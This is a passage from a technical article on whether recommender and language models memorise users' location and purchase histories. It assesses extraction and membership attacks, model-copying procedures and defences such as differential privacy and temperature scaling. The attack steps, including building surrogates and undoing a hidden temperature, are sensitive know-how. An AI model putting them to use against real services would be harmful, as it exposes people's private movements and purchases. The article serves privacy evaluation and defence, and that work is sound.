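p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

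A small p means hardly any unseen sequences reach the same score. If the researcher decides in advance to claim memorisation only when p is at most 0.01, the test will wrongly flag an unseen sequence no more than 1% of the time. A sequence that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt or score might have revealed it.

This p is almost the same as Kouam and colleagues' preference, so counting the trajectories in the most favoured tenth is effectively running the test with a 10% false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training sequences that pass. Doing the same here leaves 57 percentage points in Shenzhen, 12 in Shanghai and 79 in YJMob100K. In Shanghai, chance could account for almost half of the trajectories in the top tenth.

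Their experiment shows why the subtraction matters. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches were rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

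TrajExtract's default target is only three unknown places, so the model could plausibly predict them without having memorised the sequence. Cai and colleagues report no equivalent false-positive rate, so we can't subtract one from their 7.7%.

The test requires control sequences selected in the same way as the sequences being tested. Kouam and colleagues instead trained on the most central trajectory in each cluster and used the less central ones as references. A central trajectory has a more typical shape, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without having been trained on it. Choosing the training trajectory at random from each cluster would remove this bias.

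### Why did the worst predictor score highest?

Graph-Flashback was by far the least accurate model in Shenzhen, yet its exposure was the highest. This is possible because exposure compares a training trajectory with similar ones, and a model can give the training trajectory a tiny probability while giving the others even less. As a rough illustration, if the model gave each correct place a probability of 32%, a continuation of 96 half-hour steps would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. No attacker would find that continuation by search, however well it ranked against the references.

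Kouam and colleagues see the result as evidence that small models can memorise strongly, because Graph-Flashback represents each place with only 10 numbers, while most of the other neural models use 500. But Graph-Flashback was also trained differently, for up to 100 passes without regularisation and at a learning rate 300 times that of the LSTM models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of its design from that of its training settings.

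Its magnitude of 469 is also hard to interpret, so the ranks are safer to compare. The standard deviation is 1,230, so a few extreme trajectories may dominate the average, or the model's likelihoods may be on a different scale from the other models'.

More generally, reference trajectories may look unlikely merely because their places were rare in training. The location test matches the shape of a journey but not the popularity of the places along it. Every place in a training trajectory appears in the training data, while a reference trajectory may pass through places that do not. The model would then rank the training trajectory higher even if it had learned only which places exist and how busy they are.

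This effect should be strongest in YJMob100K, where 2,000 training trajectories cover 30,785 places, and that dataset did produce the highest scores. But the explanation doesn't fit all the results, because Shanghai has three times as many places as Shenzhen but shows much weaker signs of memorisation.

Some of this effect is still a privacy leak. If only one person in the training data lives in a grid square, a raised probability for that square reveals that someone in the data was there, but not who, unless the model links the square to a user or to the person's other places. Kouam and colleagues leave separating popular places from personal patterns to future work.

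User vectors could create a similar bias. Most of the neural models in the audit use one, including LSTM-simple, but the study doesn't specify which vector it used for a reference trajectory from someone outside the training set. An untrained vector, or another user's, could make that trajectory look less likely. This bias can't explain all of the results, because the Markov model has no user vector and still scored well above chance.

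### Are routine users or unusual users more exposed?

Both studies find that people with regular habits are easier targets, at least for extraction. Cai and colleagues' attack worked better on users who had visited fewer different places. In Shenzhen, Kouam and colleagues divided trajectories into three profiles:

| Profile | Share of trajectories | Signs of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Routiners, who repeat a few places | 9.5% | Strongest, with preferences mostly below 0.1 |
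| Regulars, who mix routine and exploration | 65.3% | Moderate |
| Scouters, who often visit new places | 25.2% | Weakest |

In all three datasets, signs of memorisation increased with how long people spent in one place and how often they returned to the same places. The area a person covered was a less reliable predictor. In Shenzhen, people who travelled very little or very far showed stronger signs than those in between, but this pattern didn't hold everywhere.

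Repetition is a likely cause, because the model gets many chances to learn the location of a home from each night spent there, but only one chance to learn the location of a clinic from a single half-hour visit.

These findings seem to conflict with research on images and text, where outliers are usually the most vulnerable. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern as that research in their membership attacks. Their attack on complete trajectories worked better when a trajectory crossed few others, and when the user had few check-ins or trajectories.

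Extraction needs the true sequence to have a high probability, while membership inference needs training on the sequence to have changed that probability a lot. Suppose a model gives each of three steps in a commute a probability of 90%, and would have given 80% without that user's data. The whole commute then has a probability of 73% instead of 51%, so it is easy to extract, but the user's data made it only 1.4 times as likely. Suppose instead that one clinic visit has a probability of 5% with the user's data and 0.01% without it. An attacker may never pick the visit out of a list of candidates, but training on the user's data made it 500 times as likely.

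Users who visit few different places can be vulnerable to both attacks, because their data can also leave a distinctive trace if few other people visit those places.

Kouam and colleagues found that routine users had the strongest scores within each dataset, but YJMob100K, where movements were the most varied, had stronger scores overall than the other two. They suggest that the model had few shared patterns to learn there and memorised individual trajectories instead. The large number of rare places could also explain at least part of the stronger scores.

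### What happens with further training?

Cai and colleagues' membership attacks kept improving as training continued, because the model's outputs for seen and unseen data became more different. TrajExtract also kept improving, even after the model had begun to overfit.

The attack recovers more training sequences once the model overfits, and this increase is the best evidence of memorisation in the extraction results. An overfitted model gets worse at predicting unseen journeys, so better general prediction can't explain the increase. The model must be relying more on details of its training data. But this reasoning covers only the increase, and ordinary prediction could still account for many of the sequences the attack recovered before overfitting began.

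Carlini and colleagues saw a different pattern with a canary. They trained a language model on a small sample of text, and its loss on unseen text was lowest after 10 passes. The canary's exposure also peaked then and was slightly lower after 40 passes, although the canary remained the most likely candidate throughout. In another run, exposure had already reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three passes.

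The two results are compatible because a canary can't rise above first place, but the success rate over many users can keep growing as more trajectories move into the attack's top results.

### Controls that would settle the question

The simplest control is to count how often the same search returns real sequences that weren't in the training data. Cai and colleagues set aside 20% of their trajectories for validation and testing, so they could have run TrajExtract from the starting places of those trajectories and counted exact matches. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of training and held-out targets, because the training set was four times as large as the held-out set and so offered more chances of a match.

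Overlap between training and test data makes memorisation harder to establish. A Thursday commute in the test set, for example, may be the same as a Monday commute in the training set. Luca and colleagues examined five public datasets and found that about 43% to 72% of test trajectories shared at least half their points with a training trajectory. Between 7% and 14% of the shorter sequences within test trajectories matched training sequences completely.

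Cooper and colleagues treat near-copies of training data as part of the training data, because the model has effectively seen them. Leaving them among the controls makes the test too conservative, because they raise the score a sequence must exceed to count as memorised. But if every overlapping trajectory were removed, almost any commute would look memorised compared with the new journeys that remained. Luca and colleagues found that the models' top five predictions included the right place at least 90% of the time on trajectories with high overlap, and at most 5% of the time on new ones. A better control would match each training trajectory with an unseen one that overlaps equally with the rest of the training data.

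A more direct test is to retrain the model without one day of a user's data, or without any of that user's data, and see how the probability of the recovered sequence changes. Comparing the two results distinguishes a memorised day from a learned habit. The numbers below are invented.

| Training data | If the model memorised the day | If it learned a personal habit | If the sequence is common |
|---|---|---|---|
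| Everything | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Without that day | 0.2% | 28% | 30% |
| Without that user | 0.1% | 0.1% | 29% |

If a habit disappears when the user's data are removed, the model learned personal information from that user, even if it didn't memorise a particular day. In a model with user vectors, removing the user also leaves their vector untrained, so researchers would have to try an average vector or the vectors of similar users instead.

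Results vary between training runs, so one retrained model isn't enough. Cai and colleagues' membership attack on trajectories already uses 64 models of each kind, and the same models can be reused for many targets. This comparison would have shown how many of the sequences TrajExtract recovered depended on the user's data, but the study doesn't report it.

A Markov model is a control that takes much less computation. If a table of common transitions, built from other people's trips, produces the same sequence, the recommender need not have memorised it. Such tables can predict well. In Shenzhen, the Markov model's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points below that of the best neural model, and Luca and colleagues found that Markov chains did better than neural models on new journeys.

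The Markov model used as a control must be trained without the target's own trips. Otherwise it can store a transition that only one person made, and the Markov model in Kouam and colleagues' audit had a mid-range exposure score. Even with this control, a sequence that the Markov model misses isn't necessarily memorised, because a neural model may have learned a more complex general pattern.

Perfect controls may not exist. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another one to compare with those in the training data. Similarly, no one else has user 417's exact combination of home, office and clinic. Researchers can still use a looser comparison, such as people with similar commutes, as long as they describe it and limit their claims accordingly.

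Even strong evidence that a model memorised a sequence doesn't show that an attacker can recover it. Cooper and colleagues call a sequence "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with matched controls and the model can also produce it within a realistic number of queries. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts.

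## Does the attack work on other recommenders, and when scores are hidden?

Beam search can run on any model that scores the next item, whether the items are places, films or products. But nobody appears to have run TrajExtract, or a similar search, on a shopping or film recommender and counted the real histories it recovered. The evidence comes from related experiments, in which researchers used such models' outputs to copy them or planted sequences in their training data.

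### What changes outside location services

Many shopping and film recommenders don't take a user ID. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) attacked three common ones: SASRec and BERT4Rec, which are transformers, and NARM, which is a recurrent network. All three take only an ordered list of items as input, so an attacker can't query them about a specific user, and any sequence the attacker recovers comes without a user ID.

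The attacker has to single out a person through the items in the query. An attacker who knows three unusual products a colleague bought could start from those, and the model might continue with the colleague's other purchases. A query that starts from a best-selling film would fit thousands of users. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a good match could come from other people with similar tastes.

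These models use the order of the items but not the times, which makes the attack easier in one way because the attacker doesn't have to guess when anything happened.

But prediction is usually much harder. The table compares GETNext on Foursquare with SASRec models from *Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on film ratings (MovieLens-1M), video games (Steam) and cosmetics (Amazon Beauty). The last column is the accuracy of the first recommendation cubed, a rough estimate of how often a model would predict three items in a row correctly through ordinary predictive skill.

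| Data | Items | First recommendation correct | Correct item in top ten | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare | 4,556 | 34% | 71% | 3.9% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3,416 | 7.1% | 27% | 0.04% |
| Steam | 13,046 | 12.2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Beauty | 54,542 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 0.00002% |

These accuracies are for unseen items, and a model should do better on its training data. Still, an attack on a cosmetics shop's recommender could hardly succeed through good prediction alone. It would probably recover far fewer sequences than Cai and colleagues did from location models, but each exact match would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

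Catalogue size is only part of the explanation. MovieLens-1M has fewer items than Foursquare, but its users seldom rate the same film twice, while Foursquare users often return to the same places, such as their office.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

GETNext's training loss pushes the softmax of its scores towards real probabilities. Some recommenders learn from a ranking loss instead, which only compares items with each other. A common form is:

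loss = −log σ(z_true − z_other)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the true item scores 5 points higher than another item, σ(5) is 0.993 and the loss is almost zero, so training does little to widen the gap further.

Suppose the true item scores 5 points higher than every other item in the Beauty catalogue. Softmax would still give it a probability of only 0.27%, because there are 54,541 other items. The log-perplexity would therefore make the item look very unlikely, even though the model scores it well above every other item.

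The attacker can still apply softmax and run the search. Items within one reply stay in the correct order, but the gaps between their scores may not be comparable across replies, so the totals are a less reliable guide to which sequence the model favours. A beam of 50 is still guaranteed to keep any sequence that these numbers give a probability of 2% or more, but they no longer measure how likely the user's history is.

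### Items the service filters out

Shops and film services may remove items that a user has already seen. Zhang and colleagues note that some real datasets don't allow repeats within a sequence.

If the service removes only the items in the query, the filter mostly helps the attacker by excluding false candidates, although the search can then never recover a repeat purchase. If it removes everything in an account's stored history, a query under the target's account can't return the items the attacker wants, but the absence of an obvious item from the list might suggest that it is in the history.

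### What each interface reveals

Cai and colleagues' attacker sees a score for every place. According to Yue and colleagues, recommender APIs generally return rankings without probabilities and may limit the number of queries. They don't survey commercial services to support this, but *LLM4MEA* (2025) makes the same assumption. The table shows what the attacker can do with each type of reply.

| The reply contains | What the attacker can calculate | Effect on beam search |
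|---|---|---|
| Scores for all items | The softmax probability of every next item | Works as designed |
| Probabilities for the top k items | The probability of each listed item | Identical if k is at least the beam width |
| Raw scores for the top k items | Only the ratios between listed items | Comparisons between replies become unreliable |
| A ranked list | Only the order | Greedy search still works; a wider beam needs made-up scores |

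Hiding the lower-ranked items offers little protection if the service returns true probabilities for the rest. A beam search of width β uses only the β most likely items in each reply, so an attacker can run an exact search with a beam of 10 if the service shows probabilities for ten items. Cai and colleagues found that a beam of 10 was enough for a high success rate.

Raw scores for the top k items are less useful, because converting them to probabilities with softmax requires the scores of all items. The attacker could apply softmax to the listed items only, but this exaggerates their probabilities, especially when the list covers little of the total probability. For example, an item with a probability of 45% in a list that covers 90% of the total would appear to have a probability of 50%, and so would an item with a probability of 10% in a list that covers 20%.

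With only a ranked list, the attacker can't tell how confident the model is in its first choice. In the earlier worked example, the false day H–A–E–F consists of the model's first choice at every step. The memorised day H–B–C–D starts with a second choice, followed by two first choices. An attacker who adds up the ranks gets 3 for the false day and 4 for the memorised one, and so picks the false day because its total is lower. The ranked list leaves out the model's 90% confidence in C and D, which had revealed the memorised day.

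The real day might still appear further down the attacker's list, and LocExtract's hard voting for a favourite place works as before.

The length of the list also limits the attack, because the search can't follow an item that the service doesn't show. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the correct next film is in the top ten 27% of the time and in the top 100 64% of the time. Over three steps, the chance that every correct film appears is therefore about 2% with lists of ten and 26% with lists of 100.

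### Copying the model first

An attacker who sees only ranked lists could train a surrogate model on them and run the beam search on the surrogate instead. The surrogate returns a score for every item, and the attacker can query it without limit.

Yue and colleagues showed how to make the copy without any of the original training data:

1. Choose a random item and ask the target model for its top 100 recommendations.
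2. Pick one of those recommendations at random, add it to the sequence and query the model again.
3. Repeat until the sequence reaches a set length, saving the list returned at each step.
4. Build thousands of sequences in this way, then train the surrogate to rank items in the same order as the saved lists.

They allowed 5,000 sequences per model, and each sequence can take many requests. With up to 200 films per MovieLens sequence, the attack could need about a million lists. On Steam and Beauty, where the limit was 50 items, it could need 250,000. If each list takes one query, a million queries would be enough for nearly 10,000 default runs of TrajExtract against a model that shows all its scores.

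The researchers measured success by agreement, the share of the target's top ten recommendations that also appear in the surrogate's top ten. Agreement averaged 57% over nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 45% for surrogates trained on sequences of random items.

Later attacks try to produce more realistic queries. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to produce histories that resemble real ones, then uses an adversarial method to copy the target efficiently. *LLM4MEA* uses a language model as a simulated customer that reads the recommendations and picks items to suit a consistent taste. It also adds random items, because a customer who only follows recommendations sees little of the catalogue.

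The table shows top-ten agreement for the 2021 attack and for LLM4MEA, each with 5,000 sequences and no real training data. In every case, the attacker knew the target's model type.

| Attack | Data | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MovieLens-1M | 75% | 66% | 59% |
| 2021 | Steam | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| 2021 | Amazon Beauty | 43% | 36% | 29% |
| LLM4MEA | Steam | 78% | 81% | 75% |
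| LLM4MEA | Amazon Games | 67% | 71% | 51% |
| LLM4MEA | Amazon Beauty | 64% | 72% | 67% |

LLM4MEA averaged 70%. Surrogates trained on a limited sample of the real data did only slightly better, at 71%. Using the language model cost between $8 and $38 for an attack on one model.

But LLM4MEA doesn't always beat older methods. On BERT4Rec, random sequences produced better copies than LLM4MEA on two of the three datasets. In the LLM4MEA tests, random sequences also produced better copies on average than the 2021 method (63% against 56%), the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

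The agreement figures may also be higher than they would be in practice. Yue and colleagues describe an evaluation where the model ranks only 101 items for each user, the correct one and 100 random ones. SASRec placed the correct film in its top ten 82% of the time on this test, compared with 27% when Zhang and colleagues tested it. If the agreement figures use the same short lists, agreement over the full catalogue could be considerably lower.

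### Why a good copy may be bad for extraction

An attacker who wants a user's history needs the surrogate to reproduce several specific recommendations in a row. On MovieLens-1M, the 2021 copy of NARM matched the target's first recommendation 57% of the time. If each step were independent, it would match three in a row only 19% of the time.

Another problem is that the surrogate's scores may not recover the target model's confidence, which the ranked lists hide. Yue and colleagues use a ranking loss that trains the surrogate to score each item in a list above the next by a fixed margin, which is 0.75 for MovieLens. If the surrogate learned exactly that margin, softmax would give the first item 53%, the second 25% and the third 12% in every reply, whether the target model gave its first choice a probability of 95% or 2%.

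In practice the gaps vary, because the loss doesn't penalize gaps larger than the margin and the surrogate never fits every list perfectly. But the training doesn't make them match the target's confidence.

None of the three studies searches its surrogate for training sequences. Yue and colleagues built theirs to find ways to manipulate the target's recommendations, for example to promote a chosen product. For that, the surrogate only has to match the target's general behavior.

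### Planted sequences

Experiments with watermarks provide the clearest evidence that shopping and film recommenders can memorise a sequence. A data watermark is an artificial pattern that a dataset's owner adds to detect later whether someone trained a model on the data. In a study first released in November 2024, Zhang and colleagues used sequences of real items that never occurred together in the original data as watermarks.

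Their standard watermark was three unpopular items in a row, planted in the histories of up to 1% of users. To test for it, they added the first two items to the end of ordinary users' histories and checked whether the model recommended the third. SASRec trained on MovieLens-1M ranked the third item in its top ten 99.74% of the time, and still did so 85.77% of the time when they planted the sequence in only six users' histories (0.1%). Models trained without the watermark almost never recommended the third item, so ordinary prediction can't explain the result.

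Watermarks of only two items barely worked on BERT4Rec, which suggests that an attacker who starts from one known item may not be able to retrieve the next. Starting from two known items worked very well, regardless of whose history came before them. A model without user IDs can therefore tie a memorised item to the items just before it, and anyone who enters those items can retrieve it.

The choice of items also made a large difference. On BERT4Rec, a watermark of unpopular items reached the top ten in 95% of tests, compared with only 21% for one of popular items. The researchers explain that a model gets few other training signals about unpopular items, so it learns the planted pattern more easily. This puts people with unusual purchases at greater risk. However, a beam search that starts from a common item may never reach an unpopular one, so the attacker would probably need to already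 know the first unusual purchases.

Zhang and colleagues also planted sequences in the history of a single user, which is closer to real extraction. They used 10 items for MovieLens-1M and Steam and 20 for Beauty. Choosing the least popular items and a favourable position made the task easier, but they also made it harder by choosing the user with the longest history, which contained many other items. The models memorised the planted sequence in most cases, though less reliably than when many users shared it, and BERT4Rec did worst on Beauty and Steam. When the sequence had more than 30 unpopular items, the models almost always ranked the last one in the top ten, wherever the sequence was in the history.

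In each test, the researchers supplied every item in the sequence except the last. They didn't try to rebuild the sequence from its beginning, so the results show that a recommender can memorise one user's sequence, but they don't show that beam search can recover it.

### Does the copy remember too?

No published study appears to show that a surrogate retains a sequence from one real user. The closest evidence comes from a test where Zhang and colleagues tried to remove their watermark by copying the model. They used the 2021 method with 3,000 generated sequences to copy a SASRec model trained on MovieLens-1M, where up to 1% of users had the watermark.

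| Item in top ten | Original model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | 99.74% | 29.47% |
| Real next film | 27.04% | 22.12% |

The surrogate kept 82% of the original's ordinary accuracy but only 30% of its recall of the planted sequence. General patterns appear throughout the generated data, but the planted items would seldom appear together, so the surrogate had few chances to learn what came after them.

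Some of the memory survived in the surrogate, which put the planted item in its top 100 in 71% of tests. A model that had never learned the watermark would score close to zero. But about 60 users shared the watermark sequence. The researchers didn't copy a model with a watermark in only one user's history, and a weaker trace would presumably be harder to transfer.

An attacker could improve the odds by including the target's known purchases in the queries used to build the surrogate. But an attacker who can send those queries to the target could look at its recommendations directly.

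### Language models and film histories

Some newer recommenders use language models that generate each item as a short code, one token at a time. An attacker who can see the token probabilities could multiply them to get the item's probability, then continue the search as usual. These models are trained with cross-entropy loss, so their probabilities should suit beam search better than scores from a ranking loss.

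Kim and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much such models rely on item pairs from their training data. For each user, they took the 50 items that had most often followed any item in the user's history and counted how many of the model's top five recommendations were among them. A language model trained from random weights scored much lower than the pretrained version and close to TIGER, the recommender without a pretrained language model. Making the models larger had no clear effect. The test measures reliance on transitions shared across users, rather than recall of one person's history.

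Researchers have also studied whether general-purpose language models have memorised public recommendation data. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million ratings by 6,040 people. They gave each model a few example records and asked it to complete another. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for three of the models.

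| Model | Film title from its ID | User's details from their ID | Next film in a user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% |

The user's details were gender, age group, occupation and postcode. The film titles are strong evidence that GPT-4o saw the dataset, because a title can't be guessed from an ID number, but film titles aren't private.

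The results for users' histories are harder to interpret. The test supplied a user's earlier films and asked for the next one, so some correct answers could come from prediction rather than memorization. SASRec's first recommendation was right 7.1% of the time on unseen MovieLens data, not far below GPT-4o's 9.37%. The tasks aren't identical, but the comparison shows why the test needs a control on unseen histories. The smallest Llama model also did nearly as well as much larger ones on histories, which is odd because it could match under 2% of IDs to titles.

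A follow-up study, *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026), raises further doubts. It used a language model to write and refine its own prompts, which raised the share of film records that Llama 3.2 3B could reproduce from 2.68% to 26%. But accuracy for user details and ratings was below 0.1% in every setting, although the earlier study had reported 13.26% and 6.22% for the same model. The researchers suspect that models split ID numbers into meaningless pieces. That could explain the low accuracy, but not why the two studies' results differ.

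These tests also cover only models released by the end of 2024, and they complete one record at a time. They don't show that anyone can chain the answers into a user's full film history. (Some language-model recommenders also put users' histories directly into their prompts, which can leak separately from the training data, as He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, have shown.)

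### Defences that researchers have tested

An output-side defence changes what a service returns, or to whom, without retraining the model. Researchers have tested a few of these defences against related attacks, but apparently none against the beam-search attack.

Atrey and colleagues designed a defence called Pelican for the personalised location models they attacked. It divides every raw score by a small number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

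p(j) = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A low temperature pushes the highest probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, without changing the order of the recommendations. With T = 0.1, for example, two places at 50% and 40% would change to about 90% and 10%. Lowering the temperature reduced leakage by 46–54% in their main comparison, and by 75% at best. Their backward attack needed small differences in probability to compare the possible earlier places.

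Pelican would probably make a beam-search attacker's first guess worse. As T approaches 0, a sequence's total depends only on how far each place scores below the model's first choice at that step, so the greedy sequence always ranks first. In the worked example, that sequence is the false day. The memorised day would still have a fairly good total, because B was a close second and both later places were first choices, so it could appear among the attacker's other guesses.

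Pelican also depends on keeping T secret. An attacker who knows T can raise each returned probability to the power T and rescale the results to add up to 1, which restores the original probabilities. Rounding would prevent this, but Atrey and colleagues point out that the service has to store the probabilities precisely enough to preserve their order, which is also precise enough for an attacker to undo the change.

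*LLM4MEA* tests replacing 10% of each recommendation list with random items as a defence against surrogates. On the Beauty data with NARM, this cut the top-ten agreement of LLM4MEA's surrogate from 64% to 45%, and that of a surrogate made with random sequences from 63% to 36%. Agreement for the 2021 attack's surrogate stayed at 32%. The researchers say the replacements only slightly affect recommendation quality, but they don't give a figure.

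Replacing items would be less effective against an attacker who searches the ranked lists directly. A correct item would stay in its list 90% of the time, so all three items of a short sequence would remain 73% of the time. If the service chose new random items for each reply, the attacker could also repeat a query and ignore any item that appeared only once. The service could prevent this by using the same replacements whenever a query is repeated.

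Shorter lists also produced less accurate surrogates in tests with lists of 10 to 200 items, again on Beauty with NARM. Few customers read 200 recommendations, so of the tested defences against copying, shortening the list may affect them least.

### Defences that are plausible but untested

Hiding scores should make beam search much less effective, because the attacker can no longer compare confidence between steps. But it doesn't stop greedy search or hard voting. The surrogate experiments also show that ranked lists still reveal much of a model's general behaviour.

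Rounding probabilities to the nearest whole per cent would probably do little to stop the attack. The default beam of 50 is certain to find any sequence with a total probability of at least 2%. Every step in such a sequence also has a probability of at least 2%, so none would round down to zero.

**Random noise** in the scores would stop the attack only if it were large enough to change which sequences the beam search keeps, and noise that strong would also affect the recommendations. If the service adds fresh noise each time, an attacker can repeat a query and average the scores. Averaging 100 repeats reduces the typical error to a tenth. Adding the same noise each time a query is repeated prevents this, although the attacker might still try many slightly different queries.

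Query limits would hinder surrogate attacks more than direct ones. Building a surrogate may take hundreds of thousands of queries, while a direct search for a four-item sequence takes only 21 queries with a beam of 10. An attacker who can open many accounts could also get around per-account limits. A service could instead look for dozens of histories that differ only in the last item. Surrogate attacks may be harder to notice, because Yue and colleagues designed their queries to resemble a customer following recommendations.

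Refusing arbitrary user IDs looks like the strongest option for location services. If the service takes the ID from the person's login, a business partner can't ask where user 417 is likely to go next. This removes a central assumption of Cai and colleagues' attack without reducing recommendation quality. However, a company whose partners need predictions for many users would have to decide which users each partner may query.

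The equivalent for a model without user IDs is to refuse histories that the caller supplies and use only actions the service has recorded for the account. An attacker could still build a false history by clicking on items, but this would be slower, and a search with a beam of 50 would need many accounts or repeated resets.

These measures protect only the interface. An insider who can copy the model file can run it elsewhere, read every score and use any user ID the model accepts.

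## Can changes to training prevent recovery, and at what cost?

A defence built into training changes the model itself, so it still works if an insider copies the model file. Cai and colleagues tested several such defences in 2024 on GETNext with the Foursquare data. Every defence they tested against TrajExtract protected users' sequences well, but the loss in recommendation quality varied widely. The best-known private training method, applied to all the data, cut GETNext's top-10 accuracy from 71% to 4.97%.

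### Four ways to train the model differently

Two of the defences are standard remedies for overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty on large weights favours patterns that many examples support, because a model needs fairly large weights to react sharply to one user's ID in one situation. Cai and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.03. Early stopping ends training sooner, in this case after five passes through the data instead of 200, so the probability of user 417's clinic visit has less time to rise.

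The other two defences use differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, modifies every training step:

1. Work out separately how each example in the batch would change the model's weights. This is the example's gradient.
2. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
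3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to the total for each weight.
4. Update the weights with the noisy totals.

Clipping limits how far a single example can move the model, and the noise hides the movement that remains.

JFT ("just fine-tune twice") uses DP-SGD for only part of training. The company first removes the sensitive items from its data and trains the model normally, then fine-tunes it on the full data with DP-SGD. Most of the learning can happen in the first phase, which adds no noise. Cai and colleagues set the clipping threshold to 10 and the two privacy parameters, explained below, to δ = 0.001 and ε = 1 or 5. They ran one version that protected nearly all sequences and another that protected a random 30%.

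### How well did they work?

The researchers plotted the number of sequences TrajExtract recovered against each model's top-10 accuracy. They conclude that weight decay, early stopping and JFT all protect sequences well, whether the target is every sequence or only the 30% subset. The chart doesn't give exact values, but its accuracy axis starts at 40%, so even the setting that lowered accuracy most left a usable recommender.

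Plain DP-SGD isn't on that chart, but the omission matters little because the right place is among that model's ten best guesses only 4.97% of the time. At that rate, the chance of this happening at three steps in a row is about one in 8,000.

Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their other attacks (see the table) that no single defence is good enough. They used Geo-Ind, which replaces a sensitive place in the training data with a random one nearby, only against LocExtract.

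| Attack | Protecting all the sensitive data | Protecting a random 30% |
|---|---|---|
| TrajExtract (sequences) | All tested defences work well | All tested defences work well |
| LocExtract (favourite place) | JFT and Geo-Ind cut success from 30% to 1%, for a 10% drop in accuracy | JFT and Geo-Ind work, at negligible cost |
| Membership of a user-place pair | No defence is adequate; JFT helps but costs a lot of accuracy | JFT still costs about 20% in accuracy |
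| Membership of a trajectory | JFT costs a lot of accuracy | JFT works, at a small cost |

User-place pairs are the hardest to protect because the company has to remove so many of them before the first phase of JFT. This breaks up the sequences, and the model may learn false connections from them. The researchers attribute the better results on sequences to the attack being difficult and heavily dependent on memorisation.

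When favourite places are protected, the performance loss is concentrated on those places, so the 10% average over all predictions understates the loss there. The next table covers only cases where the user's actual next stop was their most visited place.

| Model | First recommendation is that place | First recommendation is within 400 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 63.6% | 71.8% |
| JFT | 7.3% | 23.6% |
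| Geo-Ind | 0.0% | 53.2% |

JFT protects favourite places largely by making the model bad at recommending them. A user might be glad that the app no longer suggests their home, but less pleased if it stopped suggesting their favourite café.

Selective protection also requires the company to know what is sensitive. An experiment can conveniently treat a random 30% as sensitive, but a real company would have to find the clinics, the homes and the visits whose meaning only the user knows. Facing a similar problem with text, Carlini and colleagues trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed any sentence on which the models disagreed, but still missed some secrets. In JFT, anything the company overlooks goes through ordinary training in the first phase, with no formal protection.

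### What ε and δ mean

Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with a particular record in the data and once without it. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible outcomes:

Pr(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without the record) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. An outcome can be anything that follows from the trained model, including "the attacker's first guess is user 417's clinic day". The limit therefore applies to extraction, regardless of the attacker's search method or number of queries.

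If the attacker would make that guess one time in 1,000 when the clinic day is not in the data, then with δ = 0.001, including the day raises the chance to at most about 0.4% for an ε of 1. For an ε of 5, the limit is about 15%, because e⁵ is about 148. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually do less well.

Differential privacy gives no such assurance for predictable sequences. If an attacker could recover an ordinary commute 30% of the time from a model trained without the user's record, differential privacy does not lower that 30%. It limits how much training on the record can add to that rate, which is the part of the leak that should be called memorisation.

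The other parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. A company that published each trajectory in full with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Cai and colleagues trained on about 14,160 trajectories (80% of 17,700), so this company would publish 14 of them on average. For that reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records, which here means below 0.00007. They used 10⁻⁹ in their experiments. A guarantee with a δ of 0.001 is too loose to rule out the exposure of 14 people, but it doesn't mean that they were exposed, because Gaussian noise doesn't fail by publishing whole records.

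The value of ε is also less certain than it looks. Cai and colleagues give this formula for the noise:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The formula covers a single noisy release, but training at their default settings takes about 88,500 steps. Privacy loss builds up over these steps, although each adds less than a full release would because it uses only a small random batch. They don't mention how they combined the two effects, so their ε of 5 is best read as a rough label.

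### Why the noise destroys personal habits

For ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives σ = 0.76. With a clipping threshold of 10, the noise added to every weight at every step has a standard deviation of about 7.6.

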